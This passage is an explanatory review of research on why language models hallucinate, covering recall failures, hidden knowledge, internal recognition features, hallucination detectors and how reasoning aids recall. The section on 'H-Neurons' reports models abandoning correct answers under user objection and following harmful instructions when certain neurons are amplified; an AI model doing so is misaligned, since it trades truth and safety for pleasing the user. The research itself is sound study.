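The same error can count as a confabulation in this test and a recall failure in the other. Suppose a model is asked which famous band played its first concert at the Boardwalk, and it names the wrong Manchester band in every paraphrase without expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues would call this a confabulation. But the model might still complete a passage about Oasis's first concert with "the Boardwalk". Calderon and colleagues would then say that it had encoded the fact, and would record a recall failure if reasoning did not help. The paraphrases could not reveal this, because they all ask for the band and none supplies the passage. Kim and colleagues allow for such cases by describing the knowledge behind a confabulation as absent or inaccessible.

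The opposite disagreement is also possible. If the model answers correctly even once by luck, its error is classified as a semantic illusion, even if the model could not complete the original passage and so had not encoded the fact.

Both groups tested Gemma 3 12B. Calderon and colleagues found that it had encoded about 53% of the facts it did not know without reasoning. Kim and colleagues classed 62% of its errors as semantic illusions. The two figures are fairly close, but this may be a coincidence because the questions and definitions differed.

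The two studies also report different effects of wording, but their findings are compatible. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect in 104 comparisons of direct wordings with conversational ones. Kim and colleagues found that changing the wording, instructions or randomness corrected most of the errors they studied. Rephrasing can correct some answers and make about as many others wrong, which leaves average accuracy unchanged. Kim and colleagues started only from wrong answers and counted an error as corrected if any one of many attempts succeeded.

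#### What existing methods detect and correct

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers from 2021–2025 with "hallucination" in the title to see whether other researchers make these distinctions. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as different from estimating uncertainty. About 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, but most of those had not checked whether rephrasing the question or changing the settings would remove the error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

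The researchers then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of these detect errors from signs of uncertainty. When the models were not invited to abstain, these seven corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. They also gave their highest scores to answers that already expressed doubt, so such a method can look effective when it mainly flags answers that already carry a warning. When the models were invited to abstain, few confabulations remained, and these methods missed half of them.

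Methods that supply external knowledge did better on confabulations but still corrected only about 20% of them. This result is hard to interpret because the added text may not have contained the missing fact.

The large difference in correction rates supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, but some of that difference would be expected with any method. A semantic illusion is by definition an error that can disappear when the model answers again, so almost any change to how the model answers should correct a few. Kim and colleagues point out that the methods did not use the paraphrases or the labels, so the result does not follow from the definitions alone. But they did not compare the methods with just asking the model again.

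### Wrong answers to questions a model usually gets right

A stricter standard reduces the problem of lucky guesses. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three open models each question six times. They counted a model as having the knowledge only if it was right every time, and as lacking it only if it was wrong every time. They excluded questions with mixed results.

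They then changed the prompt for the questions that a model had always answered correctly. The mildest changes asked for factual answers or presented the question in the voice of an invented character. A more misleading prompt described a student named Bob who needed only half marks to pass a test, and another began with several wrong answers to other questions. The models got 4–24% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. Prompts that began with wrong answers caused the most errors, but even the request for factual answers led to error rates of 4–12%. For example, Llama 3.1 8B first answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when asked to be factual.

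Simhi and colleagues next added an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, despite any problems in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on facts the models had stored, but only 1–3% of the errors on facts they lacked. This difference is a practical reason to distinguish the two kinds of error, since a model that lacks a fact needs an outside source or should abstain.

The instruction itself may not have caused the corrections. Some errors followed a request for factual answers, and another request of the same kind corrected 17–34% of them. It seems more likely that these answers were unstable and that almost any change to the prompt could change some of them back to correct ones.

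The researchers also trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. The classifiers did better than chance, so the two kinds of error differ to some extent inside the model as well as in its behavior.

### Answers that a model recognizes but does not give

All of these behavioral tests require the model to produce the right answer in some setting. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models encode but do not produce at all. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

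K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The score can be external or internal. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of responding "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe that the researchers trained to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external score they tried, they conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

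One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer put the right answer higher in three pairs, and asking the model to judge each answer raised this to five. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

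The internal K was on average 40% higher than the best external K across about 1,700 questions and three open models. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies considerably between models.

The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never generated the correct answer in those samples. Some of these rankings may be luck, because a question can have few distinct candidates. A random ordering of the six answers in the Volvo example would put both correct answers first one time in 15. Chance is less likely to explain the overall gap, which was statistically significant for every model and each of the four kinds of question.

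This hidden knowledge could improve an answer only if the right one was among those the model had sampled. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they took the most likely token at each step, and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers. When the researchers added the right answer wherever the model had failed to generate it, the probe chose correctly 32% of the time. Because that figure includes the added answers, it doesn't measure how often the models could have answered correctly on their own.

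Gekhman and colleagues tested models with only 7–9 billion parameters and used one wording per question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models would recall some of this apparently hidden knowledge in a more suitable context, such as the training passage where the fact first appeared.

A very small cue can be enough for a model to recall a fact it got wrong. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, excluding answers that were only one token long. A random first token lowered accuracy.

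However, the cue gives away information, especially if the first token is a whole word, so a corrected answer does not prove that the model had stored the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong openings that the model had initially considered equally probable, for the same type of answer. The models continued the right openings more confidently, and their own reasoning also solved most of the questions that the cue had corrected. Both results suggest that they had stored the facts. But when the researchers had the models try different first characters without revealing the answer, accuracy improved little, because the models still preferred their own wrong openings.

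## What happens inside a model when it recalls a fact or invents one?

Behavioral tests can reveal that a model has stored a fact it fails to recall, but they cannot show where in the model's computation the failure occurs. Researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal activity while it answers, then alter that activity and see how the answer changes. They have found stages of recall that can fail separately, and features in some models that indicate whether a name is familiar. Hallucination here means a false statement about the world.

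### Layers, attention and features

A model represents each token of its input as a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer has two main parts. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, using several units called attention heads. The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector:

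new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer, or to the output of a single block, to see which tokens get the highest probabilities. This gives only a rough idea of what the vector contains, especially in the first layers.

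A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions in a model's activity that represent concepts such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. Researchers can test what a feature does by strengthening or weakening it while the model is running, which they call steering.

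### How a model completes "Beats Music is owned by"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each model, the researchers used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They describe three steps:

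1. **Attributes gather at the subject.** In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information about Beats Music to the vector of the name's last token.
2. **The relation moves to the end.** Attention carries information from "is owned by" to the last token of the sentence.
3. **The model extracts the answer.** In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to select one attribute, "Apple", from the subject's vector.

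To check the first step, Geva and colleagues used the subject's vector to score words and took the top 50. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 words typically appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Disabling early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while disabling attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

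Next, they blocked the last token from drawing on other parts of the sentence. Cutting it off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words instead lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the model extracts the answer.

In 68% of GPT-2's sentences, at least one attention block produced an output that favored the final answer over every other token. Just before this, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads were not merely copying the most prominent attribute. The researchers did not observe this extraction in the other 32% of sentences.

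Attention heads also store some facts. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% of those in GPT-J, an attention head's weights directly linked the subject to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward blocks are important for recall in GPT-style models but found that Qwen models rely more on attention.

### Two points of failure

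Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, used the same account of recall to study wrong answers. They gave three models about 80,000 unfinished factual statements and took each model's most probable capitalized token as its answer, so the models could not abstain.

For each error, the researchers checked the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer didn't rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved too little knowledge about the subject, and called the error an enrichment hallucination. If the right answer reached the top 1% in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but then selected something else, and called the error an extraction hallucination.

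| | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Pythia (6.9 billion) | GPT-J (6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Share of errors from enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Share of errors from extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

A second experiment supported the division. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's input vectors and kept the cases in which the noise made the model prefer the right answer. They then swapped the outputs of individual blocks between the runs with and without noise to estimate which blocks contributed to the error. Feed-forward blocks in the lower layers contributed most to enrichment hallucinations, and attention blocks in the upper layers contributed most to extraction hallucinations.

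The two kinds of error also differed in how strongly the model associated the subject with each answer. In extraction hallucinations, the model associated the subject strongly with the right answer (1.17 on the researchers' measure) and even more strongly with the wrong one (1.69). This resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association displaces a rarer one. In enrichment hallucinations, both associations were weaker, at 0.47 for the right answer and 0.81 for the wrong one. Yu and colleagues also write that models were less certain when making enrichment errors, but their own figures suggest the models were slightly more certain.

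Enrichment hallucinations correspond only loosely to missing knowledge, and extraction hallucinations only loosely to failed recall. The top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, which could include a common answer, such as the name of a large country, even if the model had never learned the particular fact. Conversely, a fact stored in an attention head would not show up in the feed-forward outputs, so it could be misclassified as missing.

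The table shows that GPT-J answered slightly more questions correctly than Pythia, which is a reason for caution about Yu and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-J made more enrichment errors because it lacked general knowledge. The shares may depend partly on how each model arranges its computation.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model that fails to recall a fact could still avoid a false answer if it detected the failure. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that partly serve this purpose in three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a very large set.

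The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features responded almost exclusively to one group or the other, across all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The misspelling "Michael Joordan" also activated the unknown-name feature. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

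Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat versions of the models on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time, and could even make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

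The researchers had found these features in the base models, so post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to declining to answer, rather than creating the signal. Without steering, the connection was unreliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

The same features also affect recall. The attention heads that extract facts normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even when the name was known. If a model mistakes a known name for an unknown one, perhaps because of an unusual spelling, it may therefore fail to extract a fact it has stored.

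These experiments added a signal about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so the results show what the features can do under strong intervention and may exaggerate their usual influence. The classification of names was also approximate, since a model can guess two facts about someone it does not know.

### Why Claude declined to answer about Michael Batkin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's feed-forward neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used it to diagram which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt, then tested the diagrams by steering Claude itself.

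Without chat formatting, Claude behaved like a base model. It completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that represent the chat format activate this group by default, and features for unfamiliar names increase its activation. Features related to sport make the model more likely to name a sport, but for Batkin the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

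When Claude is asked about Michael Jordan, however, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball". Claude therefore declines by default in a chat, and recognizing the name lets it answer.

Steering mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them on the question about Jordan sometimes made Claude produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

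However, strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although a similar intervention had worked on a famous player in Gemma 2 2B. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. They concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism.

#### A familiar name without the needed fact

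A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact that a question asks for. Claude invented an answer when the researchers asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude said it could not confidently name a paper.

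Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Claude decline to answer the question about Karpathy. A plausible explanation is that Claude recognized Karpathy's name, which weakened its default tendency to decline, and then gave the title most closely associated with him and his subject. The same explanation would fit the wrong titles that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation if the chatbots recognized his name.

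The experiment does not show whether Claude had stored the title of a paper that Karpathy actually wrote. Either missing knowledge or failed recall could cause the same failure, because the name activates the recognition features in both cases.

The evidence for this circuit comes from a few prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. The method also takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain how the model selects which tokens to use. But Ferrando and colleagues used a different technique and found similar recognition features in other models, and the two studies together make the general idea more credible than either would alone. Neither study measured how many of a model's ordinary hallucinations arise this way.

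### What models generate when they run out of facts

When a model neither recalls a fact nor declines to answer, it still has to generate something. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what four families of open models (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3) generate in this situation by asking for more answers than existed. One prompt began a numbered list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have only five.

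The models showed three fallback behaviors: repeating earlier answers, producing degenerate text that follows a pattern with small variations, and inventing new answers. The smallest Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers but also more invented ones. Pythia-6.9B changed in the same way during pretraining. When it had trained on only 2–4 billion tokens, it mainly repeated answers, and with more training it gave more true answers and more false ones.

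When the researchers asked models for lists about invented people, such as manga drawn by the nonexistent artist Haru Tanemura, no answer could be correct. On these lists, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of these models abstained.

Training models to follow instructions generally made them invent facts even more often. Llama 3 70B was an exception because it often ended its list early or changed the subject, but a similar share of the facts it did give were false.

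Within a single output, the models also tended to start with correct answers, then invent some, and finally repeat themselves. Choosing tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one reduced repetition but increased hallucination. Invented answers are harder for a reader to notice than repeated ones, because a varied list looks correct even when it is false.

The results show that a model needs a certain level of ability to produce a convincing false answer, so the number of hallucinations can rise as a model improves, even while it learns more facts. They do not show that a larger chatbot will invent more, because the test made abstention unlikely. The prompts were numbered lists, which encourage a model to add another entry, and base models are not trained to decline.

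### Neurons linked to hallucination

Later researchers looked for a more general signal of hallucination in individual neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six open models each trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They trained a simple classifier on these questions to distinguish the two groups by the model's neuron activity, with a penalty for using more neurons.

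The classifiers needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. For Gemma 3 27B, the selected neurons identified hallucinations in trivia answers with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up medicine, their accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 58.2% for random neurons. But on the same kind of question, the selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reached only 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

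Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero to three. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, to abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as promoting "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. One of their four tests fits this interpretation less well, because they count following a misleading passage as over-compliance, but a user who asked what the passage said would want the model to follow it.

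The classifiers also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and post-training had changed the selected neurons relatively little. Like the recognition features in Gemma, the internal signal seems to originate in pretraining.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Prediction again worked better than chance, though how well it worked varied greatly between question sets. But the selected neurons were not special. Of the 22 selected in Gemma 3 4B across three question sets, 19 had activity that correlated strongly with that of unselected neurons. Retraining the classifier on resampled data often selected different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets.

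Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's trivia score from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of the drop could reflect more cautious behavior. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that removing a few neurons would cure hallucination. The signal is real, but it is probably spread over many neurons, any of which could serve as an indicator.

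Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, reached a similar conclusion about sparsity using features instead of neurons. In Gemma 2 9B, they measured how far the model's activity was from its average on true answers. The difference between false and true answers was negligible in the early layers and grew sharply in the late ones, which they describe as a phase transition. To detect hallucinations, they then selected 100 of 131,072 features, choosing those that raised the probability of the wrong answer relative to the right one. Because of this selection, the features' tendency to favor errors is not an independent finding. The study also covers only one model.

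### Detecting errors from activity or from disagreement

Finding the cause of an error is harder than detecting it. A probe, a simple classifier like those used in earlier studies of stored knowledge, can learn to distinguish true answers from false ones without showing how the model produced them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that flag invented names and other specific items while a model is still generating a long answer. They worked in models with up to 70 billion parameters and clearly outperformed methods based on the model's uncertainty. They also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, although they were trained only on names and similar items.

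A different approach needs only the model's answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, and group those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. The semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

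semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

Here p(g) is the probability of group g, estimated as the group's share of the sampled answers. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. For example, DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday were three different dates, so each group has a probability of 1/3 and the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1. If all three dates had been the same, the entropy would be zero.

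Researchers usually compare such methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached 0.79 on average. A probe on the model's internal activity reached 0.69, as did a version of entropy that treated different wordings as different answers. A single feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in an earlier Gemma model reached 0.73 on their questions. That feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

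Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example, a model was asked when a television service was launched and answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

#### Errors that never vary

A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations, whereas Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that persist through every rewording. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it may give the same false answer ten times. The entropy is then zero, as it would be for a fact the model knows well. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant for such cases.

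Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the consequences in four open models. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. They then tested how well several methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers:

| Method | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
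|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. Correct answers vary at least occasionally, while these errors do not, so the errors can look more certain than correct answers. Probes lost some accuracy but still did much better than chance. They scored lower when Tan and colleagues trained them on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse, which is closer to how a detector would have to work in practice.

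The probes in this comparison did much better than the one Farquhar and colleagues tested. Tan and colleagues used a small neural network on whichever layer worked best, while the earlier probe was a simpler classifier on the final layer. The ranking of the two approaches therefore depends on the probe's design as well as the kind of error.

Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model can therefore make fewer mistakes overall while sampling detects a smaller share of them.

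Internal activity also fails to reveal some false answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that have little connection with the subject from those that rest on a strong but misleading association. The model produces the second kind through much the same process it uses to recall a true fact. Methods that use internal activity to tell these answers from true ones performed poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.48–0.69 for a LLaMA model. The paper concludes that internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This fits the extraction hallucinations that Yu and colleagues described, in which the wrong answer had the stronger association.

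A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore also gave each answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's activity. Combining this probe with the one trained on the original model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. The method should help least with misconceptions that are common in web text, which both models have probably learned.

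## Does reasoning before answering improve recall?

Models answer questions from memory better after generating a reasoning trace, the text a model produces for itself before its final answer, even when the question takes no deduction, such as naming the tenth king of Nepal. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered about half of the facts that models had encoded but failed to recall. Later experiments suggest how a trace helps, but also that false statements in it often accompany false answers. Some reasoning models also hallucinate more than earlier models, meaning that they make more false statements about the world.

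### Answers a model can reach

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Each model can work in both modes, so the weights, and the facts stored in them, were the same in each comparison. They used 1,000 closed-book questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions come from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?".

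Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is right. If c of a model's n sampled answers are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a question that a model answers correctly 5 times in 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

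If reasoning only makes right answers more frequent when the model already produces them now and then, the model without reasoning should catch up given enough attempts. But if reasoning leads to answers that the model otherwise almost never generates, the gap should remain. With up to 100 attempts, the gap remained for all three models and often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

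Some of the successes may be lucky guesses, as in tests that rephrase a question many times, so reasoning could raise pass@k just by making the answers more varied. Lucky guesses are less likely on EntityQuestions, where the researchers chose four kinds of question with many possible answers, and reasoning helped there too.

Breaking a question into steps does not seem to explain the gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a single fact, and reasoning did not help significantly more on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. But there were few such questions, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Reasoning helped the less accurate models most, perhaps because they leave more of their stored knowledge unrecalled when they answer directly.

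### Filler text in place of a trace

One explanation is that a reasoning trace gives the model more computation. A model that answers immediately has to find the fact in a single pass through its layers, while each additional token adds another pass that can build on earlier ones.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Compared with answering without reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The model might just work better in reasoning mode, so the researchers also tried a single "Let me think.". This did worse than the repeated version, so the length of the filler mattered.

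In one example, a model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. The reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not run. The model also answered 2018 after filler text of similar length, but answered incorrectly after a single "Let me think." Because 2018 and 2019 are adjacent years, this could be luck, and the averages are better evidence.

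On SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k generally improved as filler increased to about 2,000 tokens, then declined. No amount of filler matched real reasoning across the range of k, but filler came close on a single attempt, where real reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two question sets. Filler therefore accounted for most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy.

### Recalling related facts first

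The traces mostly listed candidate answers, described searches or mentioned related facts, and seldom contained logical steps. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. The idea comes from psychology, where priming means that thinking of one concept can make related ones come to mind more easily.

They used a language model to extract the facts from each reasoning trace, then removed any that only repeated the question or that linked it to the right answer or the model's own answer. They gave the remaining list of facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. The list recovered most of the gain in pass@k and did much better than filler of the same length. The list worked even better when it replaced the trace with reasoning switched on. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far less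 text.

A question about the tenth king of Nepal shows how reasoning can improve recall. Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed ten kings and correctly gave the tenth as Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when it was given the other facts from its reasoning, but not the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. When it was given filler instead of those facts, it named the seventh king.

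When a text lists the first nine kings, the tenth name usually comes next. The reasoning trace may therefore work as the Wikipedia passage did in Calderon and colleagues' tests, by recreating a context close to the one in which the model learned the fact. However, the example is not typical of single-fact questions, because listing the kings also helps the model count.

Some of the remaining facts could still mention the right answer without connecting it to the question, which might have narrowed the choice. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the list helped less but still clearly outperformed filler.

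### False facts in the trace

The model generates these related facts from its own weights, so some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 traces for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the facts by searching the web. They excluded traces that contained no facts and traces with facts that the checker could not judge. The table shows how often the remaining traces led to a correct answer.

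| | All facts true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Difficulty could explain this difference, because a model that knows little about a subject will tend to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces containing a false fact and at least ten without one, and excluded questions that the model always or never answered correctly. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers after traces with a false fact against the share after traces without one. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

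If those lines pass close to the origin, traces with a false fact are about 15% less likely to reach a right answer. The drops in the table are 36% and 55%, so difficulty accounts for much of the raw difference. Even 15% may be too high, because some of the shares come from as few as ten traces, and random variation in the values on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. The researchers also did not insert false facts into otherwise identical traces, so something else could have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

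Reasoning could still plausibly cause some errors. An early mistake can steer the rest of a trace, because a model is often more likely to build on a statement than to withdraw it. Researchers call this snowballing. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that long traces can amplify early mistakes. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a manual review of 200 cases that traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps, but this does not show that the models would have been right without those steps.

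Gekhman and colleagues estimated that using only reasoning traces whose facts were all true would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This selection has limited practical use, because a system that can check facts on the web could also look up the answer there. The researchers suggest rewarding true intermediate facts during training instead, but they did not test this.

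### Training a model to reason for recall

Reasoning models learn to reason mainly on problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether this training also teaches them to reason well when recalling facts, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. For example, a model might recall Australia's capital more easily if it first listed the country's major cities and considered the idea of a purpose-built capital.

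Reasoning raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and from 41.4% to 55.1% for Olmo 3 7B. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%, perhaps because it had stored few of the facts. Ma and Hewitt switched reasoning off by forcing the models to produce an empty reasoning trace, which may exaggerate the benefit for models that normally always reason.

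Adding "think step-by-step" to the question raised accuracy by another 0.8 points on average, across four models and two sets of factual questions. On mathematics, the same instruction slightly lowered three models' scores but raised GPT-5.2's. Ma and Hewitt conclude that, by default, models do not reason about factual questions as well as they could.

They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for an exact answer, 0.5 for a longer answer containing the right one, and 0 for anything else, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The reward did not depend on the content of the trace. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after training.

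| Question set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Training the model to imitate its own successful traces helped less, bringing TriviaQA to 63.8%.

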